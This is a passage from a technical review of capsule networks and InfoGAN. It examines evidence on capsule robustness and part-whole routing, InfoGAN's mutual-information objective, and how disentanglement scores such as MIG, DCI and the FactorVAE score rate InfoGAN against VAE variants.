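Filter size also partly explains why the 2017 CNN did so badly on affNIST. Its filters covered 5 × 5 pixels, while those of the capsule network covered 9 × 9. When both networks had 7 × 7 filters, the capsule network still led by 75.8% to 66.7%. The original comparison did show that the capsule network beat that particular CNN, but the CNN lacked the averaging layer that most image classifiers already had.

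### Better capsule networks

Later capsule designs closed most of the gap. Gu and colleagues list 93.1% on affNIST for EM routing and 92.21% for stacked capsule autoencoders, close to their own CNN's 94.11%. The autoencoders' result is more striking because the model learns its objects without class labels. The EM result is harder to credit to routing, because the simplified capsule network reached 93.21% in the same comparison without routing. EM routing networks share their matrices between positions, which alone might explain much of their improvement.

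The best evidence for capsules on more complex images comes from *RobCaps*, by Marchisio, De Marco and colleagues (2023). They tested DeepCaps, a deeper capsule network with fewer weights than the original, against ResNet20, a residual network. They shifted, rotated and rescaled images from CIFAR-10 and a collection of German traffic signs.

| Transformed images | DeepCaps, with routing (%) | DeepCaps, without routing (%) | ResNet20 (%) |
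|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (affNIST) | 87.60 | 87.72 | 96.39 |
| Traffic signs | 84.14 | 84.54 | 89.75 |
| CIFAR-10 | 78.66 | 79.86 | 75.84 |

The paper gives two values for DeepCaps on traffic signs, 84.14% and 81.14%, and ResNet20 did better than both. Marchisio and colleagues conclude that capsules show their strength as images become more complex. Their conclusion rests on DeepCaps' three-point lead on CIFAR-10, since ResNet20 was clearly better on the other two datasets. A CNN as deep as DeepCaps but without capsules did much worse than DeepCaps on all three. This comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of the capsules, although the two networks also differed in their losses and in how they shared weights. DeepCaps slides the same small filter across its capsules, and Marchisio and colleagues suggest that this may explain its advantage over the 2017 design. They agree with the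 critics about routing, which made the network slower and slightly less robust on every dataset.

Results for adversarial attacks are similar. DeepCaps classified 37.49% of CIFAR-10 images correctly after tiny, deliberately chosen changes, compared with 1.41% for ResNet20. But ResNet20 did better on MNIST digits with a larger change, classifying 86.78% correctly compared with 1.20% for DeepCaps. Such results also depend on how well the attack suits the network. Harilal and Patil report that networks with EM routing resist attacks better than CNNs when the changes are computed from each network's own gradients, but not when they are computed on a CNN. They suspect that the standard attacks simply work poorly on capsules. Gu and colleagues left adversarial attacks out of their comparison because each new defence leads to a new attack.

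### What the numbers inside a capsule mean

Sabour and colleagues tested what the 16 numbers in a digit capsule represent, which is the question that matters most for disentanglement. They took the capsule of a correctly identified digit, changed one number in steps of 0.05 from −0.25 to 0.25, and had the decoder redraw the digit each time. One number almost always controlled the width of the digit. In the examples they show, another controlled the thickness of the stroke, and others controlled a single region, such as the loop of a 6 or the length of its upper stroke. But one number changed scale and thickness together, and another changed width and position together.

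They gave no score, so the number of mixed dimensions is unknown. They wrote only that the dimensions should learn to "span the space of variations", which requires the 16 numbers to describe every variation together but doesn't require each number to describe a single variation. As the previous section explained, the design allows any rotation of a capsule's vector, so mixed dimensions are unsurprising.

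Gu and colleagues measured the reverse relation, namely how many of the numbers react when one property changes. They rotated an image through a series of angles, recorded the variance of each number in the correct capsule and divided it by the sum of all the variances. This gives 16 shares p_h that add up to 1. The score is the distance of these shares from an even distribution:

compactness = Σ_h p_h log(16 p_h).

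The score is 0 if all 16 numbers change equally, about 2.08 if two share the change equally, and the natural log of 16, about 2.77, if only one changes. Gu and colleagues repeated the measurement for shifts, scaling and shear, and compared the capsule network with three other networks that had the same convolutional layers and a decoder.

| Network | Rotation | Horizontal shift | Vertical shift | Scale |
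|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN that reconstructs from all its features | 0.0003 | 0.0016 | 0.0009 | 0.0004 |
| CNN that reconstructs from the correct class's features | 0.0028 | 0.0038 | 0.0032 | 0.0052 |
| The same, with squashing | 0.0325 | 0.2010 | 0.3192 | 0.0146 |
| Capsule network with routing | 0.0031 | 0.0107 | 0.0464 | 0.0026 |

The third network scored far higher than the capsule network on every property. Gu and colleagues present it as an improved CNN, but they also describe it as equivalent to a capsule network without routing. The result is therefore evidence against routing and for squashing and reconstruction from a single class's vector, two other parts of the capsule design.

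All the scores are tiny compared with the maximum. The highest, 0.3192, is far below 2.08, the score for a property shared equally between two numbers. The capsule network's score for rotation means that the change is spread almost evenly over the whole vector. In Ridgeway and Mozer's terms, the digit capsules are not compact. Ridgeway and Mozer would drop that requirement, but the mixed dimensions in the perturbation study suggest that the capsules are not fully modular either. A capsule may still describe a digit's pose accurately, as the good reconstructions indicate, even if no single number in it stands for a nameable property.

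Paik and colleagues questioned whether the neurons in a capsule belong together. In networks with several capsule layers, they regrouped the capsules' neurons in an arbitrary but fixed way. If each capsule described one entity, this should have disrupted learning, but they saw no negative effect. They mention the experiment only briefly and give no numbers. The new groups were also in place during training, so the networks may have adapted to them.

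### Looking for the tree

None of these experiments directly examined which parts a network connects to which wholes. Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, examined these connections in 121 networks of different sizes, 81 for affNIST and 40 for CIFAR-10, with up to eight routing layers. They derived two predictions from the idea of a tree. A capsule should stay active when the same object appears in a different pose, because only the direction of the capsule's vector should change. It should also send its output to different parents depending on which whole its part belongs to in each image.

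To test the second prediction, they recorded each coupling over many images and computed its standard deviation. They compared this with a perfect router, which always chooses exactly one of n parents and chooses each equally often. Its couplings have a standard deviation of √((1/n)(1 − 1/n)), or 0.3 for ten parents. The ratio of the two is 0 if a capsule's couplings never change and 1 if they vary as much as the perfect router's. The following averages come from ten networks with five capsule layers, trained on digits and evaluated on affNIST:

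| Layer | Capsules | Active in an average image | Dead | Routing ratio to the next layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16.0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 16 | 11.2 | 1.1 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 16 | 5.6 | 9.0 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 16 | 3.5 | 10.1 | 0.38 |
| 5 (digits) | 10 | 3.1 | 0 | – |

Mitterreiter and colleagues conclude that the routes are almost fixed. An active capsule's parent is largely predetermined, so the connections contain little information about the particular image. The ratio is a strict standard, since a real part need not use all possible parents equally if it belongs to only a few wholes, as it may. The lowest layer provides stronger evidence, because all 16 of its capsules were active in every image. A capsule that stands for a part should be inactive when the part is missing, and different digits surely contain different strokes.

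The first prediction failed too. The more strongly an image was rotated, sheared, scaled or shifted, the less the capsules' lengths agreed with those for the original image. The same happened in the original 2017 architecture, but the result is less damaging there because which of the lowest capsules are active indicates a stroke's location, so a shifted stroke is supposed to activate different capsules. This explanation doesn't apply to the deeper networks, because each of their lowest capsules covers the whole image.

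A capsule counts as dead if its output stays near zero for all images. In the fourth layer of these networks, 63% of the capsules were dead, and in one layer of another network 29 out of 32 were. This happens because the gradient for the weight matrix between a capsule and its parent is proportional to the capsule's output, and the gradient that reaches the capsule is proportional to the matrix. When the output and the matrix are both small, training barely changes either, and in the recorded training runs no dead capsule recovered. Digit capsules avoid this because the margin loss acts on them directly.

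Harilal and Patil describe a related finding from capsule networks trained without labels. When researchers removed the margin loss and the selection of the correct capsule, the capsules no longer specialised and their couplings became similar. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, partly restored the differences. So in the supervised networks, much of a capsule's specialisation in a digit such as 5 comes from the label.

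Zhang and colleagues compared filters with labelled parts, but none of these tests does the same for capsules. The tests show that the connections do not behave as a tree of parts should, but not what the middle capsules represent instead.

### Does the missing tree explain the failure to scale?

Mitterreiter and colleagues argue that it does, and that the 2017 design will therefore probably never work beyond small images. The best accuracy of their networks on CIFAR-10 fell from 79% with two routing layers to 69% with four and 43% with six. Dead capsules are a good explanation for this decline, since they leave much of a deep network unused.

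Dead capsules cannot explain why the original network, with its single routing layer, has not scaled, because no capsule died in the best network of that kind. A simpler explanation is the number of weights it needs. The routing layer has a matrix for every pair of lower and higher capsules, which takes 1.5 million weights for MNIST but about 44 billion for ImageNet photographs of 224 × 224 pixels in a thousand classes. According to Mitterreiter and colleagues, the best capsule network of any kind reached 60.07% accuracy on ImageNet, when the leading classifiers were at about 90%.

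Their routing results are also less uniform than their text suggests. They write that equal couplings give better accuracy than routing. On affNIST this was true of all 21 networks listed in their appendix, and the best routed network reached 88%, against 92% with equal couplings. On CIFAR-10, routing was equal or better in all 21, and some networks with equal couplings hardly learned. The list shows only the best networks, which may favour routing if they were selected by their routing scores, but it still doesn't support the general statement. Paik and colleagues had found the opposite of this CIFAR-10 result, using a much stronger feature extractor in front of the capsules. Routing may help more when the features it receives are poor.

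### The implementation or the idea

Defenders of capsules can reply that these results count against particular networks, not against the idea that vision should work with parts and poses. The critics largely agree: Mitterreiter and colleagues call the 2017 network an insufficient implementation of an appealing concept, and Paik and colleagues ask for a better routing algorithm. In 2017, Sabour and colleagues claimed only that one simple implementation worked, and they expected capsules to need many more small insights to overtake a mature technology.

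The reply is reasonable for stacked capsule autoencoders, which have no routing rounds and whose part poses have a geometric meaning by construction. The searches for a tree did not include them. The reply is less convincing for the many designs that, like the 2017 network, distribute each capsule's output by a softmax. Mitterreiter and colleagues expect similar problems in these designs, and the controls of Paik and colleagues covered several of them. Capsules also have no formal definition, which makes the idea hard to test apart from its implementations, and no experiment can count against the idea if every failure is blamed only on the network tested. Hinton's later proposal, GLOM, would build the tree without routing, but nobody had implemented it when Mitterreiter and colleagues wrote in 2023.

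Some descriptions of capsule networks do not reflect the test results. A year after Gu and colleagues, Harilal and Patil state that routing lets a network learn hierarchical representations, "essentially carving out a parse tree". Later in the same overview, they infer from the poor results of stacked capsule layers that the hidden capsules may not be learning the features they should.

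## How does InfoGAN make a code control one kind of variation?

InfoGAN adds one term to the training objective of a generative adversarial network (GAN), a kind of network that learns from unlabelled images to generate new ones. InfoGAN generates each image from a short list of numbers, called a code, and the added term rewards it for images from which another network can work out the code. Chen and colleagues hoped that each number in the code would then control one visible property, such as the slant of a digit.

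### Two competing networks

A GAN consists of two networks, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, compared to counterfeiters and the police. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an image G(z). The discriminator D receives either a real image from the training data or a generated one, and outputs the probability that the image is real. Both networks train on the same objective:

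min_G max_D V(D, G) = E_{x∼data}[log D(x)] + E_{z∼noise}[log(1 − D(G(z)))],

where E stands for an average. D raises V by giving real images values near 1 and generated ones values near 0. G lowers V by producing images that D rates as probably real. Training alternates between the two, adjusting D on a small batch of images and then G. Early on, D rejects the generated images so confidently that the second term hardly changes with G's weights, so in practice G maximises log D(G(z)) instead.

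For a given generator, the best possible discriminator is

D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_G(x)).

An image three times as common among the real images as among the generated ones gets a value of 0.75. With this discriminator, V equals −log 4 + 2 · JSD(p_data‖p_G). The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two distributions are, and is zero only if they match. V is therefore at its minimum, −log 4 ≈ −1.39, when the generator reproduces the distribution of the data exactly, and it reaches 0 when the two distributions don't overlap at all.

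Goodfellow and colleagues also prove that training reaches this minimum, but only for a generator that can represent any distribution and a discriminator that is always optimal. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) points out that the proof does not apply to real networks, because training adjusts their weights rather than adjusting the distributions directly.

### Why the inputs need not mean anything

At its optimum, the objective depends only on the distribution of the generated images, not on which input produced which image. Suppose again that digits vary only in slant and thickness, that all four combinations are equally common, and that the generator receives two random bits. There are 24 ways to assign the four pairs of bits to the four kinds of digit, and all of them produce the same distribution. In eight of them, one bit controls the slant and the other the thickness. In the remaining 16,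 at least one bit changes both. If the generator received a third bit, it could ignore that bit.

Some generators ignore part of their input. An early version of pix2pix, a GAN that turns one image into another, received random noise along with the source image. According to *Toward Multimodal Image-to-Image Translation* (2017), the generator ignored the noise, and the final version left it out. *Stacked Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016) describes the same behaviour in generators that receive noise together with features from a higher layer. Both kinds of generator could rely on a second, informative input. An ordinary GAN would draw the same image every time if it ignored all its noise, but it can ignore a few of several dozen numbers without doing any worse.

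### Splitting the input

Chen and colleagues divide the generator's input into noise z and a latent code c, so that an image is x = G(z, c). The noise supplies the details that the code does not describe. The split has no effect by itself, because the generator can still produce the same distribution of images for every value of c. They therefore add a reward for mutual information between the code and the image:

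min_G max_D V(D, G) − λ I(c; G(z, c)),

where λ sets the weight of the reward. The designer fixes H(c) by choosing the distribution of the codes, so the generator can increase the mutual information, H(c) − H(c|x), only by reducing H(c|x).

### The lower bound, line by line

Computing H(c|x) requires P(c|x), the probability of each code given the image. The generator runs only from code to image, so an exact calculation would have to consider, for each code, all the noise vectors that could have produced the image. An auxiliary network Q(c|x) estimates this probability instead, and the estimate leads to a lower bound on the mutual information:

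1. The definition of conditional entropy gives I(c; x) = H(c) + E_x E_{c′∼P(c|x)}[log P(c′|x)].
2. Adding and subtracting log Q(c′|x) gives I(c; x) = H(c) + E_x[KL(P(·|x)‖Q(·|x))] + E_x E_{c′∼P(c|x)}[log Q(c′|x)]. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL is the average of log P − log Q under P.
3. KL is never negative, so without it the right-hand side can only be smaller: I(c; x) ≥ H(c) + E_x E_{c′∼P(c|x)}[log Q(c′|x)].
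4. This average still seems to require samples from the unknown P(c|x). However, pairs of codes and images have the same joint distribution whether one starts with an image and samples a code for it, or starts with a code and generates an image. The code that produced the image can therefore serve as the sample, and the bound becomes L_I(G, Q) = H(c) + E_{c∼P(c), x∼G(z,c)}[log Q(c|x)].

The gap between the bound and the true mutual information is the average KL divergence, which is zero when Q matches the true posterior. If a code has two equally likely values and each image makes one of them 80% likely, the mutual information is 0.69 − 0.50 = 0.19 nats.

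| Probability that Q gives the likelier value | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% (correct) | 0.19 |
| 95% (overconfident) | 0.05 |

The mutual information depends on the generator G, so training Q can only narrow the gap between the lower bound and the mutual information. To raise the mutual information, G must learn to make images that leave less uncertainty about their codes.

The bound dates from 2003, when Barber and Agakov used it in *The IM Algorithm* for communication over noisy channels. In their terms, InfoGAN's code is the message, the image is the signal and Q is the decoder. They show that raising the bound also raises a lower limit on the probability of reconstructing the message correctly. Wang, She and Ward (2019), in *Generative Adversarial Networks in Computer Vision*, describe G and Q together as a kind of autoencoder. InfoGAN works in the opposite order to an ordinary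 autoencoder, turning a code into an image and then back into a code.

### The auxiliary network

Q shares most of its layers with the discriminator, so it adds little computation to training. In the network for MNIST digits, they share two convolutional layers and a fully connected layer of 1,024 units. After these shared layers, the discriminator has a single output, while Q has another layer of 128 units before its outputs. For a code with ten possible values, Q outputs a probability for each value. For a continuous code, it outputs the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian.

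The MNIST program released by Chen and colleagues estimates the bound from 128 generated images at a time. It draws codes and noise at random, generates the images and finds the probability Q assigns to each image's code. It averages the logarithms of these probabilities and adds the entropy of the code. If Q always assigns a probability of 0.9 to the correct value of a ten-way code, the estimate is 2.303 − 0.105, or about 2.20. If Q assigns a probability of 0.1 to every value, which is equivalent to guessing, the estimate is zero.

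The program subtracts this estimate from the losses of both the generator and the discriminator network, which includes Q. The layers that D and Q share therefore learn to predict the code as well as detect fakes. G competes with D but cooperates with Q, because accurate predictions of the code lower both losses. Goodfellow and colleagues had already suggested training a network to predict z from the image, and noted that this could be done after the generator was trained, whereas InfoGAN also uses the prediction to train the generator.

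The weight λ needs more care with continuous codes because the information they carry has no upper limit, whereas a ten-way code can carry at most 2.30 nats. For a code spread evenly between −1 and 1, the bound is about 1.58 nats if Q's typical error is 0.1, and about 3.88 if the error is 0.01. The generator could therefore keep increasing the reward by encoding the number more precisely. Chen and colleagues set λ to 1 for discrete codes and typically use a smaller λ when some codes are continuous. The MNIST program keeps λ at 1 but fixes the standard deviation of Q's Gaussians, which turns the reward into a penalty on the squared error of Q's estimate.

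### Ten values and ten digits

The first experiment tested whether the generator would use a ten-way code. The bound quickly rose to about 2.30, the maximum, so Q could identify the code behind nearly every generated image. In an ordinary GAN with the same kind of Q, but no reward to the generator for raising the bound, the bound indicated that the images carried little information about the code. Chen and colleagues note that an ordinary GAN with a different architecture might produce images that carry more. Calvo Ordoñez, Nikolić and Ujváry repeated the comparison in *InfoGAN and beyond*, and their bound also reached 2.3.

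A bound of 2.30 means Q can distinguish the ten groups of images, but the groups don't have to match the ten digits. Chen and colleagues trained a network with 62 noise variables, one ten-way code and two continuous codes between −1 and 1. To find out what each code controlled, they changed one code at a time while holding the others and the noise fixed.

Changing the ten-way code usually changed the digit in the generated image. With each value matched to a digit, the code could classify MNIST images with an error of 5%. This is much higher than the 0.39% of the CNN that Sabour and colleagues trained with labels, but InfoGAN was trained without labels. The match was not perfect even among the generated images, since one of the values that mostly produced 9s also produced a 7.

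One continuous code controlled the digit's rotation and the other controlled its width. The images still looked like digits when the codes ran from −2 to 2, twice the range used in training. As the generator turned or stretched a digit, it also adjusted details such as the thickness of the stroke. Chen and colleagues consider this remarkable because it keeps the digits natural. However, a code that changes both width and thickness mixes two factors under the definition of modularity. Calvo Ordoñez and colleagues labelled the two continuous codes in their network thickness and tilt.

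### Faces, chairs and house numbers

Chen and colleagues repeated the procedure on four other collections of images. For chairs and house numbers, the text and appendix of their paper give different numbers of codes, so the table lists both.

| Images | Codes | Variations they describe |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-generated 3D faces | Five continuous | Horizontal angle of the head, its elevation, direction of the light, width of the face |
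| Computer-generated 3D chairs | One continuous, three or four with 20 values | Rotation or width |
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | Four with ten values, two or four continuous | Lighting, neighbouring digits |
| CelebA (200,000 photographs of celebrities) | Ten with ten values | Angle of the head, glasses, hairstyle, emotion |

The InfoGAN paper compares InfoGAN with DC-IGN on images of faces and chairs. DC-IGN, an earlier network, had learned head angle, elevation, lighting and chair rotation with some supervision. InfoGAN learned the same variations without supervision, and also learned the width of the face, which nobody had labelled.

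The results on photographs are more surprising, because each house number in the training data appears in only one lighting condition and no face in CelebA appears at several angles. InfoGAN still learned to change the lighting of a digit and the angle of a face. On CelebA, the angle was spread over the values of a ten-way code, and some values of another code produced glasses. Chen and colleagues describe only four of the ten codes for CelebA and two for the house numbers, so it is unclear what the rest controlled. Calvo Ordoñez and colleagues failed to reproduce the CelebA result, but their brief account does not explain why.

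For the faces and chairs, Chen and colleagues don't show that any single network learned all the variations in the table. They used separate learning rates and λ for head angle, elevation and lighting, though the lighting network also learned the width of the face. They chose the examples from five runs by their resemblance to the earlier supervised results, so the pictures show that a code can learn each variation, but not how often it does.

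### What the designer has to supply

InfoGAN does not need labels, and Chen and colleagues write that it "requires no supervision of any kind", but the designer still chooses the number, type and distribution of the codes. A ten-way code for MNIST relies on knowing that there are ten digits, just as stacked capsule autoencoders need the number of classes. If there are too few codes, some important properties have to share a code or be controlled by the noise input. Training also rewards any spare codes for changing something in the image, so they may divide up one property or control a trivial one.

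The code's distribution matters because the generator has to match the data as well as reveal the code. With ten equally likely values, each value produces a tenth of the images. If half the digits were 1s, the 1s would need about five of the ten values, and the other nine digits would share the remaining five. *Elastic-InfoGAN* (2019) found that, on such unbalanced data, uniform codes separated the classes less well than codes whose distribution the network learned. Among images of 3D objects, for example, the uniform code mixed up cars and cans.

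InfoGAN also draws the codes independently. If thick digits always leaned to the right in the training data, separate codes for slant and thickness would sometimes produce thick digits leaning left. The discriminator would penalise these, so the generator would do better to use the codes for something else. Independence is a reasonable approximation for slant and stroke thickness, but less so for features such as hairstyles and beards in images of faces.

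The last assumption is that the most prominent factors in the data are the ones people would name. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that unsupervised learning involves guessing which properties will be useful later. They expect a disentangled representation to help with natural tasks, such as recognising a face, but not with deciding whether an image has an even number of red pixels.

### A recoverable code need not be a concept

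The information term only requires that Q can recover the code from the image, so it does not distinguish between these two kinds of property. A two-way code that determined whether the number of red pixels was even would receive the full reward as long as Q could count them. Likewise, in the example with two random bits, Q can recover both bits under all 24 assignments, so the 16 that mix slant and thickness receive the same reward as the eight that separate them.

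Even among concepts that people use, the objective does not distinguish the ones they want from the others. *Where and What?* (Zhu, Xu and Tao, 2021) gives the example of colour, which one can describe by its amounts of red, green and blue or by its hue, saturation and brightness. The two descriptions are equally informative, so a network may learn either one unless its users specify which they want.

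The chairs show the same ambiguity. The single continuous code learned rotation in one network and width in another, with λ for that code set to 10 in the first and 0.05 in the second. Even the same value of the rotation code could correspond to different angles for different types of chair.

Something besides the information term must therefore have steered the codes towards slant, lighting and glasses. The discriminator helps by penalising unrealistic images, which limits how the generator can mark an image with its code. The number and type of codes also guide what they represent. The networks themselves probably matter too, since Q should detect a large visible change, such as a turn of the head, much more easily than whether a pixel count is odd or even.

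## How is disentanglement scored, and how does InfoGAN score?

In 2016, Chen and colleagues judged mostly by eye what InfoGAN's codes meant. Researchers later switched to numerical scores, which require images whose factors of variation are known. InfoGAN did poorly in the first scored comparisons. A better-tuned version scored almost as well as its rivals on one widely used measure but still scored lower on others.

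### The evidence of 2016

Chen and colleagues gave only one number for how well a code matched a meaning, the 5% error on MNIST digits. To calculate it, they had to pair the code's ten values with the ten digits. There are 10!, or about 3.6 million, possible pairings. Finding the best one takes labelled images, although a few for each value would be enough.

Selecting the pictures of faces and chairs from five runs could hide frequent failures. If a code controlled rotation in only 30% of runs, there would still be an 83% chance of at least one success in five. The settings also differed between factors. For the angle of the head, λ was 0.2 and the generator's learning rate (the size of its training steps) was 0.0005. For elevation, they were 0.1 and 0.0003.

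These choices bring in human knowledge, because only someone who knows what a change of elevation looks like can tell which run or setting has captured it. The problem is greater with data that people can't judge by eye, such as gene sequences and proteins, which *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (2024) names as possible applications.

Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, retrained InfoGAN on MNIST with the published settings and examined five randomly chosen runs. The codes did not have consistent meanings. The digit changed along the continuous codes, and several values of the ten-value discrete code produced the same digit. The digit often changed even when they kept an image's codes fixed and varied only the noise. Adding a third continuous code moved more of the digit's identity into the continuous codes, and giving the discrete code twenty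 values instead of ten did not keep the identity out of them.

### Variational autoencoders

InfoGAN's main rivals are variants of the variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE has an encoder, which turns an image x into a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each number in the code z. The network draws each number from the corresponding Gaussian, and a decoder tries to redraw the image from the result. Training maximises

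E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x)‖p(z)).

The first term measures how well the decoder reconstructs the image. The second measures how far the encoder's Gaussians, q(z|x), are from a standard Gaussian, p(z), in which every number in z has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An ordinary VAE has β = 1. *β-VAE* (Higgins, Matthey and colleagues, 2017) proposed larger values.

The second term penalizes storing information in the code. For one number in the code, the penalty is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²). If μ is 0 and σ is 1 for every image, the penalty is zero, but the number carries no information. If μ is 1 and σ is 0.1 for some image, the penalty is about 2.3 nats, or 9.2 with β = 4, so using the number helps only if it improves the reconstruction by more than that. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) describes this as limiting the code's capacity, which encourages the network to represent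 factors separately.

Kim and Mnih split the average of the second term into two parts:

average KL(q(z|x)‖p(z)) = I(x; z) + KL(q(z)‖p(z)),

where q(z) is the distribution of codes over the whole dataset. Reducing the second part pushes the numbers in the code towards independence. Reducing the first part removes information about the image, which is nearly the opposite of what InfoGAN's objective rewards. A large β therefore tends to make reconstructions worse.

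Their own method, FactorVAE, leaves β at 1 and adds a separate penalty on dependence between the numbers, γ · KL(q(z)‖∏q(z_j)). A second network helps estimate this penalty by learning to distinguish real codes from codes whose numbers come from different images. Independence is not sufficient for disentanglement, since numbers that carry no information about the image can also be independent.

VAEs can also leave surplus codes unused, because their training objective doesn't penalize this. InfoGAN's objective rewards information in every code, so its results depend more on choosing the right number of codes.

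### How the scores work

All the main scores require images with recorded factors. The usual test set is dSprites, which has 737,280 black-and-white images, one for each combination of 3 simple shapes, 6 sizes, 40 orientations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions. The factors behind photographs of celebrities are unknown, so researchers still judge disentanglement on them by eye or by indirect measures. To score InfoGAN, researchers use the auxiliary network Q to estimate the codes of each test image.

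*Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations and Their Evaluation* (2020) divides disentanglement scores into two kinds. Some need an experimenter to hold a factor fixed, while others start from a table of how strongly each code relates to each factor.

The β-VAE score is of the first kind. The experimenter picks a factor, such as size, and generates pairs of images that match in size but otherwise vary at random. For each code, the experimenter takes the absolute difference between the two images' values and averages it over many pairs. A linear classifier predicts the fixed factor from these averages, and its accuracy is the score. If one code carries size and nothing else, its average difference is zero whenever size is fixed, which the classifier can use to identify size as the fixed factor.

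Kim and Mnih found that the classifier can reach 100% accuracy even if the codes miss one factor. Their example is a β-VAE with codes for horizontal position, vertical position and size, but none for orientation. When orientation is fixed, the differences in all three codes are nonzero, and the classifier learns that this pattern means orientation is the fixed factor.

They therefore proposed the FactorVAE score, which also fixes one factor but uses a whole group of images, for example 100. For each code, it divides the variance within the group by the variance over the full dataset, then picks the code with the lowest ratio. After many such groups, each code is assigned to the factor that was fixed most often when that code was picked. The score is the share of groups in which the picked code's assigned factor is the one that was fixed. With five factors, guessing gives 0.2. A missed factor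 now lowers the score because no code's variance reliably falls when that factor is fixed.

The mutual information gap (MIG), from *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018), is of the second kind. For each factor v_k, it takes the two codes that share the most information with it:

MIG = (1/K) Σ_k [I(z_first; v_k) − I(z_second; v_k)] / H(v_k).

K is the number of factors, and dividing by the entropy H(v_k) keeps each term between 0 and 1. A high value means one code carries much more information about a factor than any other code.

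Eastwood and Williams train a predictor for each factor and record how important each code i is for predicting factor j, as R_ij. Their three scores are known together as DCI. For disentanglement, they turn each code's importances into shares P_ij = R_ij / Σ_k R_ik and compute

D_i = 1 + Σ_j P_ij log_K P_ij.

A code's disentanglement score is 1 if it matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The overall score is the average across codes, weighted by their importance. Completeness applies the same calculation to each factor's shares across the codes. Informativeness measures how accurately the predictors recover the factors.

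### A case where the scores disagree

Suppose again that digits vary only in slant s and thickness t, each 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally common. A packed representation puts both factors in one four-valued code, s + 2t, and fills a second code with noise. A doubled representation has three codes, s, s and t. With ideal data and a random forest (a set of decision trees) as the DCI predictor, the scores are:

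| Score | Packed: (s + 2t, noise) | Doubled: (s, s, t) |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE score | 1 | 1 |
| FactorVAE score | 0.5 (chance) | 1 |
| Mutual information gap | 1 | 0.5 |
| DCI disentanglement | 0 | 1 |
| DCI completeness | 1 | 0.68 |

In the packed representation, the first code completely determines both slant and thickness, and the noise code carries no information about either. The gap is therefore as large as possible for both factors. Completeness is also perfect, because no factor is spread over several codes. But the first code is equally important for both factors, so its disentanglement is zero.

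The two classifier scores also differ. The average difference in the first code is 1 when slant is fixed and 0.5 when thickness is fixed. The β-VAE classifier can separate these values, so it succeeds even though neither factor has its own code. The FactorVAE score depends only on which code varies least. This is always the first code, because its variance falls to 80% of normal when slant is fixed and to 20% when thickness is fixed, while the variance of the noise stays at 100%. The majority vote can assign this code to only one factor, so it is wrong half the time.

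The gap and completeness therefore measure what Ridgeway and Mozer call compactness, whereas DCI disentanglement measures modularity. A paper that reports only the gap could give a thoroughly mixed code a perfect score. DCI disentanglement also depends on the choice of predictor. A random forest recovers both factors from the packed code without error, which gives a score of 0. A linear predictor would explain only a fifth of the variance in slant, and the score would rise to 0.08.

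### The first comparisons with InfoGAN

According to the *β-VAE* paper, β-VAE scored significantly better than all baselines and, unlike InfoGAN, trains stably and has only one setting to tune, β. But researchers have to choose β using weakly labelled data or by looking at the images, so this method also involves human selection.

Kim and Mnih tested InfoGAN more broadly on dSprites. They mainly used InfoWGAN-GP because the original version was unstable. InfoWGAN-GP replaces the usual GAN objective with one based on the Wasserstein distance, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. Their model had four continuous codes and a three-way code for shape. They tried eleven values of λ, six amounts of noise and several learning rates, with ten runs per setting.

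Kim and Mnih called the scores "disappointingly low". The best run learned only size as a separate factor and put some information about position into the code meant for shape. Using five continuous codes and no discrete code did not improve the scores. Neither did a larger network, although its images looked slightly more realistic. On the same data, the best average FactorVAE score was about 0.82 for FactorVAE and 0.73 for β-VAE. Kim and Mnih acknowledged that they had not tuned InfoGAN's architecture extensively, but considered it a weakness if InfoGAN needed such tuning.

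### What better training changed

In *InfoGAN-CR and ModelCentrality* (2019), Lin, Thekumparampil and colleagues started from Kim and Mnih's InfoGAN implementation but returned to the ordinary GAN objective. They raised the learning rates, used five continuous codes and added spectral normalisation, which steadies training by limiting how sharply the discriminator's output can change as an image changes. They compared the resulting scores with earlier published ones and with those of FactorVAE networks they trained themselves. All the scores below are for dSprites.

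| Model | FactorVAE score | DCI disentanglement | Modularity | MIG | β-VAE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE, earlier result | 0.63 | 0.30 | – | 0.10 | – |
| β-VAE, earlier result | 0.63 | 0.41 | – | 0.21 | – |
| InfoGAN, earlier result | 0.59 | 0.41 | – | 0.05 | – |
| FactorVAE, γ = 40 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| InfoGAN, retuned | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.22 | 0.87 |
| InfoGAN-CR | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.37 | 0.95 |

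Retuning raised InfoGAN's FactorVAE score from 0.59 to 0.82, level with this FactorVAE network and just below the best setting, which scored 0.83. The information objective was the same, so the earlier score reflects how that network was trained more than the objective itself.

The other columns have no consistent winner. FactorVAE's mutual information gap is about twice that of the retuned InfoGAN, while InfoGAN has a clear lead on Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity score. FactorVAE scores higher on DCI disentanglement, which is also meant to measure modularity, so the results don't clearly show that InfoGAN's codes, like the doubled representation, are modular but not compact. Lin and colleagues computed DCI disentanglement with random forests whose depth they set separately for each factor, following the developers of another GAN. The conflict between the two modularity scores may therefore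 come partly from how they are estimated.

The order is partly reversed on 3DTeapots, a set of computer-generated teapots. The retuned InfoGAN scores higher than FactorVAE on the gap (0.34 against 0.24) and on DCI disentanglement (0.62 against 0.55), but slightly lower on the FactorVAE score (0.76 against 0.79). Several of these differences are within the reported errors.

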